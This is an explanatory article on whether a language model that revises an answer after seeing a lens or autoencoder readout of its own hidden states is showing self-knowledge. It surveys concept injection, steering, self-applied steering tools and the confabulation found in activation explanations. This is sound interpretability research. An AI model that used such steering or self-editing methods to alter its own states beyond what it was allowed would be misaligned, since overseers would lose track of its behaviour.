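# When a language model changes its answer after seeing a readout of its own internal states: self-knowledge or a response to new text?

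## A model answers, sees a readout of its own processing, and answers again

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text by computing with long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent, and some of their tools turn the numbers into words. A person can paste those words into the conversation, tell the model that they came from its own processing, and ask the same question again. Sometimes the second answer differs from the first. The model may have used the words as information about its own processing, or the answer may have changed only because the prompt contained new text, which can affect a model's output whatever the text is about.

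Whether language models can know anything about their own internal states is an open research question. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected "thoughts" directly into models' networks and found that the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them. Those models had to detect the thoughts unaided. When a model answers again after seeing a readout, a tool has already identified the internal state and supplied the result as text, so a second answer that matches the readout is easier to produce and is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

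Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "They met at the bank at noon" and asks what "bank" means in it. The model answers that it means a financial institution. The user then runs a tool on the model's internal numbers for the word "bank", taken about halfway through its processing, and the tool lists the words "river", "shore", "water" and "money". The user pastes this list (the readout) into the conversation, explains where it came from, and repeats the question. The model now answers that "bank" means the riverside.

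We need to know something about how the model produces the two answers to judge whether it discovered that it had really been thinking of a river.

### Tokens, hidden states and the cache

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each add something to it. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, works with a small Google model that has 34 layers; larger models have more. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. (Research papers also speak of activations, or of the residual stream.)

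Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the hidden state at the first layer encodes little more than which token it belongs to. At the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it is likely to write next. Tools like the one in the example read the middle layers because the computation between these two points happens there. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model makes a new one for each token it writes.

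Inside each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, but only earlier ones, and a second step then processes the result at each token separately. When the model computes its hidden states for "bank", it can use "They met at the" but nothing later, so those states cannot contain what "at noon" adds to the meaning of the sentence.

When the model writes its second answer, it can still use what it computed earlier in the conversation. At every layer, it uses each token's hidden state to compute "keys and values", the numbers that attention works with. It stores these in the key-value cache, where later tokens can use them. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist pictures the cache as one block of memory per layer, with one cell per token. At each layer, a new token writes to its own cell and reads the earlier cells in the same block. What the model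 computed at "bank" therefore stays available for the rest of the conversation. The cache only saves the model from recomputing these numbers, and processing the same tokens again without it would give the same results.

### The text route and the direct route

The hidden state at "bank" can influence the second answer in two ways. One passes through the readout. The tool turns the hidden state into four words, the user pastes them in, and the model computes new hidden states from them, which shape the answer. This is the text route. On the direct route nobody writes anything down: the numbers from "bank" sit in the cache, and attention draws on them while the model produces its second answer. (The first answer is in the conversation as well, and it too is text that the hidden state helped to produce. But it favours the financial reading, so it does little to explain a switch to the riverside.)

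Anyone can use the text route, including a different model or a person who never saw the first exchange. Only the model that holds the cache can use the direct route, which can carry far more information than four words can. A model would need the direct route to check the list against what it had computed.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the two routes separately and found that both can influence a model. They had models write short passages about two meaningless places, labelled for example "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", over twelve turns. During the six turns about one of the zones, they added a vector representing pleasant or unpleasant feeling to the model's hidden states, a technique known as concept injection or, more loosely, steering. Then they switched the vector off and asked the model to choose a zone.

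Berg and Kaiser measured this choice with two caches. One was left over from the steered conversation, and they built the other by running the same words through the model again without the vector. With the rebuilt cache, the more pleasant the vector had been, the more the model favoured the zone. Only the words could account for this, since the vector had changed what the model wrote. The effect was generally stronger with the original cache, and because the words were identical, the difference must have come through the stored states. Berg and Kaiser then repeated the test with passages the model had written without steering, adding the vector only while the model processed the finished text. They found an effect of similar size, which held clearly in five of the seven models. When the text about a zone was pleasant, adding an unpleasant vector while rebuilding the cache could reverse the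 model's preference.

This is good evidence that the direct route can change a model's answer, but much weaker evidence that the model knows what is changing it. In a further test, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a character called Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. They conclude that the vector mainly gave the zone a value that would influence whoever was choosing. If the vector had instead recorded the model's own condition, steering during Maya's visits should have shifted the model's choice less.

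In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly by asking a model about the injection itself. They injected a concept such as "death" or "programming" while a 64-layer model processed a fixed first turn, then removed the injection and asked whether anyone had injected anything. The text of the first turn was the same either way, so the injection could affect the answer only by the direct route, through the model's internal states. By default, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model might draw on its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

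The document contained no hint as to whether an injection had taken place in that conversation, yet it greatly affected how much of the cached information showed up in the answer. So the two routes can interact. In the "bank" example, a displayed readout might similarly act partly through the meaning of its four words and partly by prompting the model to make more use of what is already in its cache.

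In both of these experiments the researchers tampered with the hidden states, unlike in the "bank" example. *MEMENTO* (2026) gives a case without tampering. A model summarises blocks of its own reasoning, and later tokens are then prevented from attending to the original blocks. They can still use the cached states for each summary, which the model computed with the full block in view. When the researchers discarded those states and recomputed the cache from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, even though the words of the summaries had not changed. The states behind a piece of text, including a readout, depend on what came before it.

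A fresh conversation starts with an empty cache, so it removes the direct route if the user brings over only the readout and a question, such as "A tool computed these words from a language model's processing of the word 'bank'. Which sense do they suggest?" If the user replays the earlier exchange, the same tokens in the same order produce the same hidden states, and the direct route is open again. Berg and Kaiser could replay the text and still cut the route because the replay left out the vector. Putting the readout before the sentence creates a different problem, because the model then computes a new hidden state for "bank" with "river, shore, water" already in its context.

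### A web tool from July 2026

In July 2026 the head of a small AI lab announced a loop of this kind on the forum Hacker News, in a post whose title begins *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI*. The tool runs on open models and uses the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic's paper on verbalizable representations. The lens lists the words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce now or later. Given a prompt about a symbol made of "three curving lines of water", the tool shows "ocean", "sea" and "surf" in the layers before the model reaches "waves". Users can also change the hidden state. Inserting "fire" in the middle layers shifts the answer to something about heat.

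The maker also added a feature that lets the model receive the readout of its own middle layers, choose a concept in it to suppress or amplify, and run the prompt again with that change.

This is a hobby-scale demonstration. The maker describes a 48-hour-old project on a small model, with a few test prompts and rented hardware, and built the self-editing feature for fun and out of curiosity. The announcement includes no results for that feature and no comparison with a concept picked at random or by a person. The demonstration is useful here because it is a clear example of the loop and works differently from the "bank" example in one important way.

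### Adding text and editing the hidden state

In the "bank" example, the only change is that the readout is added to the prompt. This is the text-only form of the loop. If the second answer differs, the added text caused the change, perhaps by altering what the model retrieves from its cache.

The web tool uses a read, edit and rerun form. For "bank", the model would read "river, shore, water, money" and pick a word to amplify, such as "river". The tool would then add the corresponding vector to the hidden states and run the original question again. The edit produces the new answer, and the prompt can be identical in both runs. Reading the list affects the answer only through the model's choice of edit, and a visitor to the site who picked "river" would get the same result.

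When researchers edit a model's hidden state, they can change its answer without the model reading anything about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Anthropic's researchers measured how far the hidden state pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left the rest of the hidden state alone. The answer became 6. *J-Space* also reports a larger set of tests, in which swapping one concept for another gave the fitting new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Neuronpedia, a site that offers the same kind of lens for public use, found smaller models easy to "oversteer", so users had to apply swaps at fewer layers. A strong edit made with a hobby tool on a small model is therefore likely to change the answer, whoever chose the edit.

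In this form, only the choice of edit is still of interest, and the work on that is somewhat more careful. A team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spent two or three days of a hackathon giving two Qwen3 models a tool for applying 40 steering vectors to themselves. In a placebo condition, calling the tool did nothing to the model's hidden states. When the tool presented the vectors as drugs, the models often acted intoxicated even in the placebo condition, so they were responding to the label's text alone.

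In a separate quiz, the team hid the vector's name and asked the model which of ten descriptions fitted it. They replaced the model's turns with a blank placeholder so that no steered text could reveal the vector. The larger model scored 14.3 percentage points higher when it had access to the steered part of the cache than when the team had cleared the steering from it, and the smaller model scored 8.2 points higher. Accuracy was still modest and varied widely between vectors. Some information about an edit can therefore reach a model's answer through the cache, without appearing in the text, but the quiz does not show that the models used this information when choosing what to apply.

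Berg and Kaiser offer a hint that a model's choice of edit can depend on the state the edit would change. They gave one model a tool for removing whatever vector they had imposed on it. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under a strongly unpleasant vector, about 7% under random vectors, and 4–5% under pleasant ones. But the vector was active while the model chose, and the model could also see text it had written under that vector, so the result does not separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the text.

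### What the two explanations disagree about

The text-only form is harder to interpret because reading the readout is itself supposed to change the model's answer. The readout arrives as tokens, which even a model with excellent self-knowledge would have to process like any others. Saying that the model "only responded to tokens" is therefore no objection to the self-knowledge explanation.

Models trained to describe their own hidden states explain them better than other models can, but this advantage is not enough to show self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes it to the architecture, because a model already computes in the format of its own hidden states, while any other model first has to translate them. On that view, the advantage does not imply a distinct kind of processing.

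The two accounts differ on what the model computes from the tokens in the readout. On the first, "river", "shore" and "water" raise the score of "riverside" as they would if the user had copied them from a dictionary. The statement that they came from the model's own processing has no effect, or only prompts the model to take the list seriously. On the second, the model uses the list as evidence about how it processed "bank" the first time, and changes its answer because of what that evidence implies. Both accounts predict "riverside", so the new answer alone doesn't show which is correct.

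## How hidden states are turned into text, and how far the text can be trusted

The model in the "bank" example can learn about itself from "river, shore, water, money" only if the list accurately describes the hidden state it came from. How likely that is depends on the tool. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens are fixed calculations that return a ranked list of tokens. A natural language autoencoder is a trained pair of language models that returns several paragraphs of prose.

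### The logit lens

Call the model's final step "unembed". Besides multiplying the last hidden state by the output matrix, it rescales the state to a standard size beforehand and turns the scores (called logits) into probabilities afterwards. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there:

logit lens(h) = unembed(h)

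Here h is the hidden state. For "bank", the result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the top few entries are the readout. The method needs no training and very little computation.

The logit lens relies on the strong assumption that a middle layer already stores each concept in the same pattern of numbers that the output layer will use, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains. This is roughly true near the end of the network but often fails earlier on. According to earlier work cited in that paper, logit lens readouts are biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude has to think of Mars in order to answer "red". The logit lens returns "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but until a little over halfway through the model it returns fragments such as "vah"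 and "valea".

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens adds a correction before the same final step:

lens(h) = unembed(J h)

J is a square matrix that describes how, on average, a small change to h affects the hidden states at the final layer. Each layer has its own J. For a single prompt, a table called the Jacobian, written ∂h_final/∂h, describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j gives how far the i-th number of the final hidden state moves per unit change in the j-th number of h, when the change is small. Because the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, Anthropic's researchers averaged it over a thousand passages of 128 tokens to get J. They included every position in each passage and, for each position, the effects on that token and all later ones.

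To see why the Jacobian lens multiplies h by J, suppose a model stored "river" as a high value in the 10th number of a middle-layer hidden state, and later layers moved it to the 500th, where the output matrix converts it into a high score for the token "river". The logit lens would miss it, because the 500th number is still near zero at the middle layer. J would have a large entry linking the 10th number to the 500th, so the 500th number of J h would be high. Real models spread a concept over many numbers, but the same principle applies. If the later layers changed nothing, J would be the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, and the Jacobian lens would give the same result as the logit lens.

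Averaging is useful because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing with the concept in that prompt. The average keeps mainly the general tendency. Counting later tokens also matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". By the second word the model has already looked up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The review notes that versions of the lens that count just the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's benchmarks.

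Because the lens is based on an average over many contexts, a word near the top of its list is one that such a hidden state tends to produce, but the state may not have produced it in this context. The lens can only list single tokens, so the concept "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the researchers could not make sense of some readouts from later layers. A combination of about 25 lens words never accounts for more than 10% of a hidden state's variance, so even an accurate list leaves out most of the state.

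### Checks on the lenses

To test a lens, researchers need cases where they know what the model must be computing. Anthropic's team wrote six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate concept, such as Mars, that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts better than the logit lens on all six sets, though only narrowly on two. The team also tested the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. Of the three, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token and the Jacobian lens was the worst. But the tuned lens was the worst at finding the intermediate concepts, because it tended to produce the final answer instead.

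The team then deleted the intermediate concept from the hidden state. On prompts that needed several steps of reasoning, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. Together with the swap from "spider" to "ant", this is good evidence that the listed words often correspond to something the model uses. A readout alone can't establish that. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) describes lenses as observational and reports that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always the ones where an intervention had the most effect.

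Results on other models are mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later one. This confirms that the method can write a concept into a small model's hidden state. It is weaker evidence that the method can read concepts from hidden states, since a vector derived from its effect on the output ought to raise the word's score.

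The outside reviewer and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and repeated several of Anthropic's tests. The tests involving other languages and typos worked, but those involving poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On factual questions with two steps, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the test gave little evidence that the lens had found a separate intermediate step. The reviewer still found the paper's main claims persuasive, but expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

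In an independent test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested of the small version and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. That is unsurprising, because the Jacobian lens also predicts the next token badly on Claude. But it also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which should be its strength. The test has little bearing on large current models, because GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well and the test didn't look for intermediate concepts. It is still a reason to be wary of readouts from a small model, like those in the web tool from July 2026, unless someone has tested the lens on that model.

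### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get prose out of a hidden state by training two copies of the model they want to read. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate of the hidden state, ĥ. The researchers then compute the squared distance between the original and the estimate:

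error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the estimates are no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if they are perfect. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

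This procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the text in some runs became unreadable while the score kept rising. They solved this by first training both copies on summaries of text snippets, in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading each snippet would be "thinking about".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is enough to identify the hidden state. For example, "the plumber at number 12" can lead a visitor to the right person even if that person is an electrician. A 2026 experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument. The experimenters started one autoencoder from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, it explained 68% of the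 variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder, but a judge model rated under 1% of its claims about the text as accurate. The ordinary autoencoder's accuracy was only about 8%, down from 21% before the reinforcement stage.

### Editing "rabbit" into "mouse"

Reconstruction can't settle whether a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing the description would change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's explanation of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme.

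The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

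The edit may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with another experiment, in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt offers a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, even though the edit named no number. The setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through the public version of Claude. Still, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that the main theme of an explanation can match something that affects the output.

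They don't show that the rest of the explanation is accurate. In the rabbit case, the explanation identified the correct theme but also quoted earlier lines that did not exist.

### How much of an explanation is false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared each claim with the text the original model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half the words. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

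Still, given only one of these explanations, another model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The invented names suggest how an explanation can be inaccurate and yet informative. They are wrong, but a reader can tell from them that the passage concerns somebody's real name, and two of them sound a little like it. Such false details can help the reconstructor, so training does not discourage them. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three models, false claims and bad writing became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly flat rate of false claims.

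These percentages measure agreement with the input text, so a claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the hidden state if the model had inferred something that isn't in the text. That can't explain most of the errors, because many of the claims are explicitly about what the text contains.

In explanations from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about the general theme held up, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check claims one by one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) nevertheless argues for judging faithfulness claim by claim. That seems right when an explanation is shown to the model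 it describes, because a user who pastes in the whole explanation gives the model several claims at once, and it may change its answer because of a false one.

### Reading the state or guessing from the text

A description of a model's hidden states may be true even if it reflects nothing about how the model processed its input. For example, anyone who reads "They met at the bank" can guess that the hidden states might represent rivers or money. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of tests for this problem. It defines privileged information as whatever can be learned from hidden states but not from the input or from prompting the model.

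Li and colleagues tested two older methods on models with about 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a prompt and lets a model continue from there, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. An input-only baseline gave the same model the original text and the question but no hidden states. On Llama, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64%. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 68% and LIT 61%. Patchscopes scored far lower on both models.

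A describing model can guess from the input text without being shown it, because the hidden states contain much of that text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input from a full layer of hidden states, then answered the questions using only the rebuilt text. This matched LIT on most of the tasks.

They then tested cases where guessing would fail. They taught a target model facts about invented people with invented attributes, and asked the describing model, which had not been taught these facts, to read them from the target's hidden states. Both methods scored zero. In the reverse case, where only the describing model had been taught the facts, it answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, although the facts were not in the target's hidden states. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, as each attribute had at most ten possible values. This is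 strong evidence that a fluent description can come from the describer's own knowledge. It also makes agreement between similar models hard to interpret. An autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the model would likely have made the same guesses.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and some evidence now suggests that these do better. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Autoencoders made for the original models, before this training, named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. However, a clever reader might guess the word from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the hidden states of the trained and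 original models, which should remove much of what comes from the text alone. They still recovered the word for most of the models.

The clearest evidence that the explanations draw on hidden states comes from a 2026 control experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, which used one of Anthropic's released autoencoders. The experimenter ran the model on the same neutral text with and without an unrelated injected concept, such as "elephants" or "secrecy". When the concept made up only a small part of the hidden state, the explanation named it 46% of the time, compared with 0% without the injection. The text was the same in both cases, so guessing from the input can't explain the difference.

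So autoencoders do read something from the hidden state, but it is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary use. An injected concept is simple and artificial, yet the autoencoder still missed it more than half the time at this strength. In other trials it named the concept but invented a setting for it, such as the Batman franchise for "betrayal".

At least one good example doesn't involve injection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for and find faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

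This objection applies less to a lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and so can't add a second model's knowledge of the world. A lens can still return noise or common tokens, and even a correct list of tokens doesn't show which sense of a word the model represented.

### When the readout is wrong

In the "bank" example, nobody has checked whether the list is accurate. Suppose the hidden state mainly supported the financial reading, and "river" and "shore" came top because of noise in the averaged Jacobian. The model reads the list, takes it as evidence about its own processing, and changes its answer to the riverside. The self-knowledge explanation describes this kind of reasoning, and the model would reason the same way if the list were accurate. But here the readout has misled the model about itself, and its first answer better reflected what it had computed.

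## Why a middle-layer readout does not settle what a word means

Even an accurate readout needs interpreting. If the hidden state at "bank" does point towards "river", "shore", "water" and "money", in that order, a reader still has to infer from those words what meaning the model assigned to "bank".

The words in a readout can be ambiguous. A lens has one direction for each token, however many senses the token has, so if "bank" had come top of its own list, the user would not have learned which sense applied. "Spring" could be a season, a coil or a place where water comes out of the ground. A reader has to interpret each word by its neighbours, as in any other text. "Current" suggests moving water next to "river", but a type of account next to "money".

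The list also has no grammar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that the three concepts are present but not how they relate. If "river" appears in a readout for "bank", it might be the sense the model gave the word, something that often occurs near banks, or a reading the model had ruled out.

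### The rest of the sentence

The hidden state at "bank" can't reflect anything that comes after that word, including the user's question. The readout would have been the same whether the sentence continued with "to fish" or "to open an account".

The model can still work out the meaning at later tokens, but a tool that reads only the state at "bank" misses this. Reading the hidden states at the end of the sentence or just before the answer would better show how the model understood the whole sentence, although those states also carry information about the rest of the prompt.

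Even researchers who study ambiguity can overlook this limit. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares a model's hidden states for the same word in two sentences. The test sentences include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". A model that reads from left to right has exactly the same hidden state at "pen" in both, so comparing them there cannot reveal a difference in meaning.

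"River" could also be on the list because the model may soon produce the word, whichever sense of "bank" it eventually adopts. The sentence could naturally continue as "They met at the bank of the river", and the Jacobian lens counts words that the model may produce a little later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens mathematically as an average over anticipated future outputs, and breaks it down into short-range predictions that involve few concepts. The paper analyzes the lens in general, so it doesn't tell us how often anticipation explains the readout for an ambiguous word.

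### Words that belong to the topic

"Water" is presumably on the list because it is related to rivers, since it isn't a sense of "bank". Lenses often return related words like this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the first word of a list, "shark", its readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, including animals that had not yet appeared in the list. With 80-word lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words showed up in the readouts within the first few items. A word counted as present if it reached the top 25 at any of the middle layers.

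Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model was representing the shared category and that the lens displayed this as many individual words. Similarly, "river", "shore" and "water" may all come from a single weak association with rivers, so they may not be three separate pieces of evidence against "money".

The association may also come from outside the sentence. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model copied out a sentence unrelated to a concept mentioned in the prompt, such as citrus fruits. Mentioning the concept was enough to put it in the readout on most trials. When the model was told that the concept was irrelevant, it appeared less often, but still more often than if the prompt had never mentioned it. So "river" might be on the list only because the user talked about a river earlier in the conversation.

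### The layer at which senses separate

A readout also depends on which layer the tool reads. Scott and colleagues tested this with about 160 pairs of sentences per model, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two hidden states for the shared word, which is 0 if the states point in the same direction and increases as they diverge.

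In a second experiment, with 66 to 86 pairs per model, they moved the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the state came from.

| Model | Distance in early, middle and late layers | Matching tokens after a swap in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
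| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

In all three models, the two states are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer together again. The model still retains the distinction, because its predictions for the two sentences keep diverging until the last layers. Scott and colleagues suggest that late layers hold the distinction in a form that the angle between two states captures poorly. Readouts from a middle layer and a late layer could therefore look quite different even if the model interprets the word the same way in both.

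One reason for caution about these results is that a swap just before the output leaves the model little computation that could undo it, so the high figures for late layers are unsurprising. Another is that the two sentences in a pair differ in much more than the sense of one word. Scott and colleagues found that changes in word order produced smaller distances in Llama, using pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but those two sentences share all their words. A better control would compare "bank" in two different sentences that are both about money.

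*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) at each layer to identify which of 1,000 common word senses a token had. The probes did worse in the middle layers than in the early ones and only partly recovered later. The paper attributes this to later states representing the whole sequence more than the individual word. Another possibility is that a probe on an early layer scores well just by identifying the word and assigning its most common sense, without using the context.

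Both findings can be right, since two hidden states can move apart while the sense becomes harder for a simple classifier to identify. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a third measure in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of learned features. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences, half of which used a word in two different senses, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth, and checked whether the most active feature differed when the sense did. In GPT-2 Small this happened more often in deeper layers, which suggests that the model separates senses gradually. Features from the attention step distinguished senses better than those from other parts of the same layer, as expected if attention brings in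 the context.

Scott and colleagues also summarise a 2025 comparison of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 by Ma and colleagues, who found that the best layer for separating word senses varied between model families.

*Putting words in context* (2019) examined how much the hidden states of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, reflected a word itself and how much they reflected its context. The states used to predict a word reflected more of its context than the states that received the word as input.

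So there is no agreed layer at which a tool can read off a word's sense. If "river" ranks first at one layer, a user should at least check the top-ranked word at neighbouring layers and at later tokens.

### Mixing two countries

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how sharply a model commits to one interpretation, so they made the input itself ambiguous. A model starts from a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

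mixture = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of countries A and B. When α is 0 the input is country B, when α is 1 it is country A, and values in between give a blend that corresponds to no real word. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, for 640 combinations. For each one, they varied α from 0 to 1, recorded the hidden state at the blended token, and calculated where it lay on the line between the state for pure B (0) and the state for pure A (1).

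In the early layers, the state's position on this line changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state sat near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold value of α. Most of this shift happened between about 21% and 42% of the way through, where the change in α needed to move the state from 10% to 90% of the way along the line fell steeply. This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the result isn't a side effect of how the lens works.

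The researchers also looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In early layers, most states were close to the midpoint. By about halfway through the model, the part of the state along the lens directions had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, but in many trials the rest of the state was still near the midpoint. The rest split the same way somewhat later.

If the model handles "bank" in a similar way, a readout from halfway through could make the interpretation look more settled than it is, because the lens reads the part of the state that settles on one meaning first. But natural ambiguity may not work this way. The model never encountered a blend of two countries in training, and it may be treating the blend as a corrupted version of one real word. "Bank" has a single, normal embedding, and only the context can favour one sense over the other. The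 researchers also measured the state only at the blended token, so we can't tell from this experiment whether later words could reverse the model's choice.

### Readouts that suggest an open question

Some readouts contain tokens that seem to show the model is still working out what a text means. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found these while testing the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Four of these phrase tokens, meaning roughly "what does it mean" or "this sentence", tended to appear in readouts of ambiguous text.

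The team first noticed the Chinese tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," which reads like prose until the break suggests a song or poem. The words "song" and "poem" appeared in the readout shortly after the Chinese tokens. The Chinese tokens became much less common when the team added text that clarified the meaning. They also appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They were especially common on punctuation, which fits the idea that a model does some of its interpreting after it has read a phrase. A tool pointed only at the ambiguous word would miss any interpreting done at a later token.

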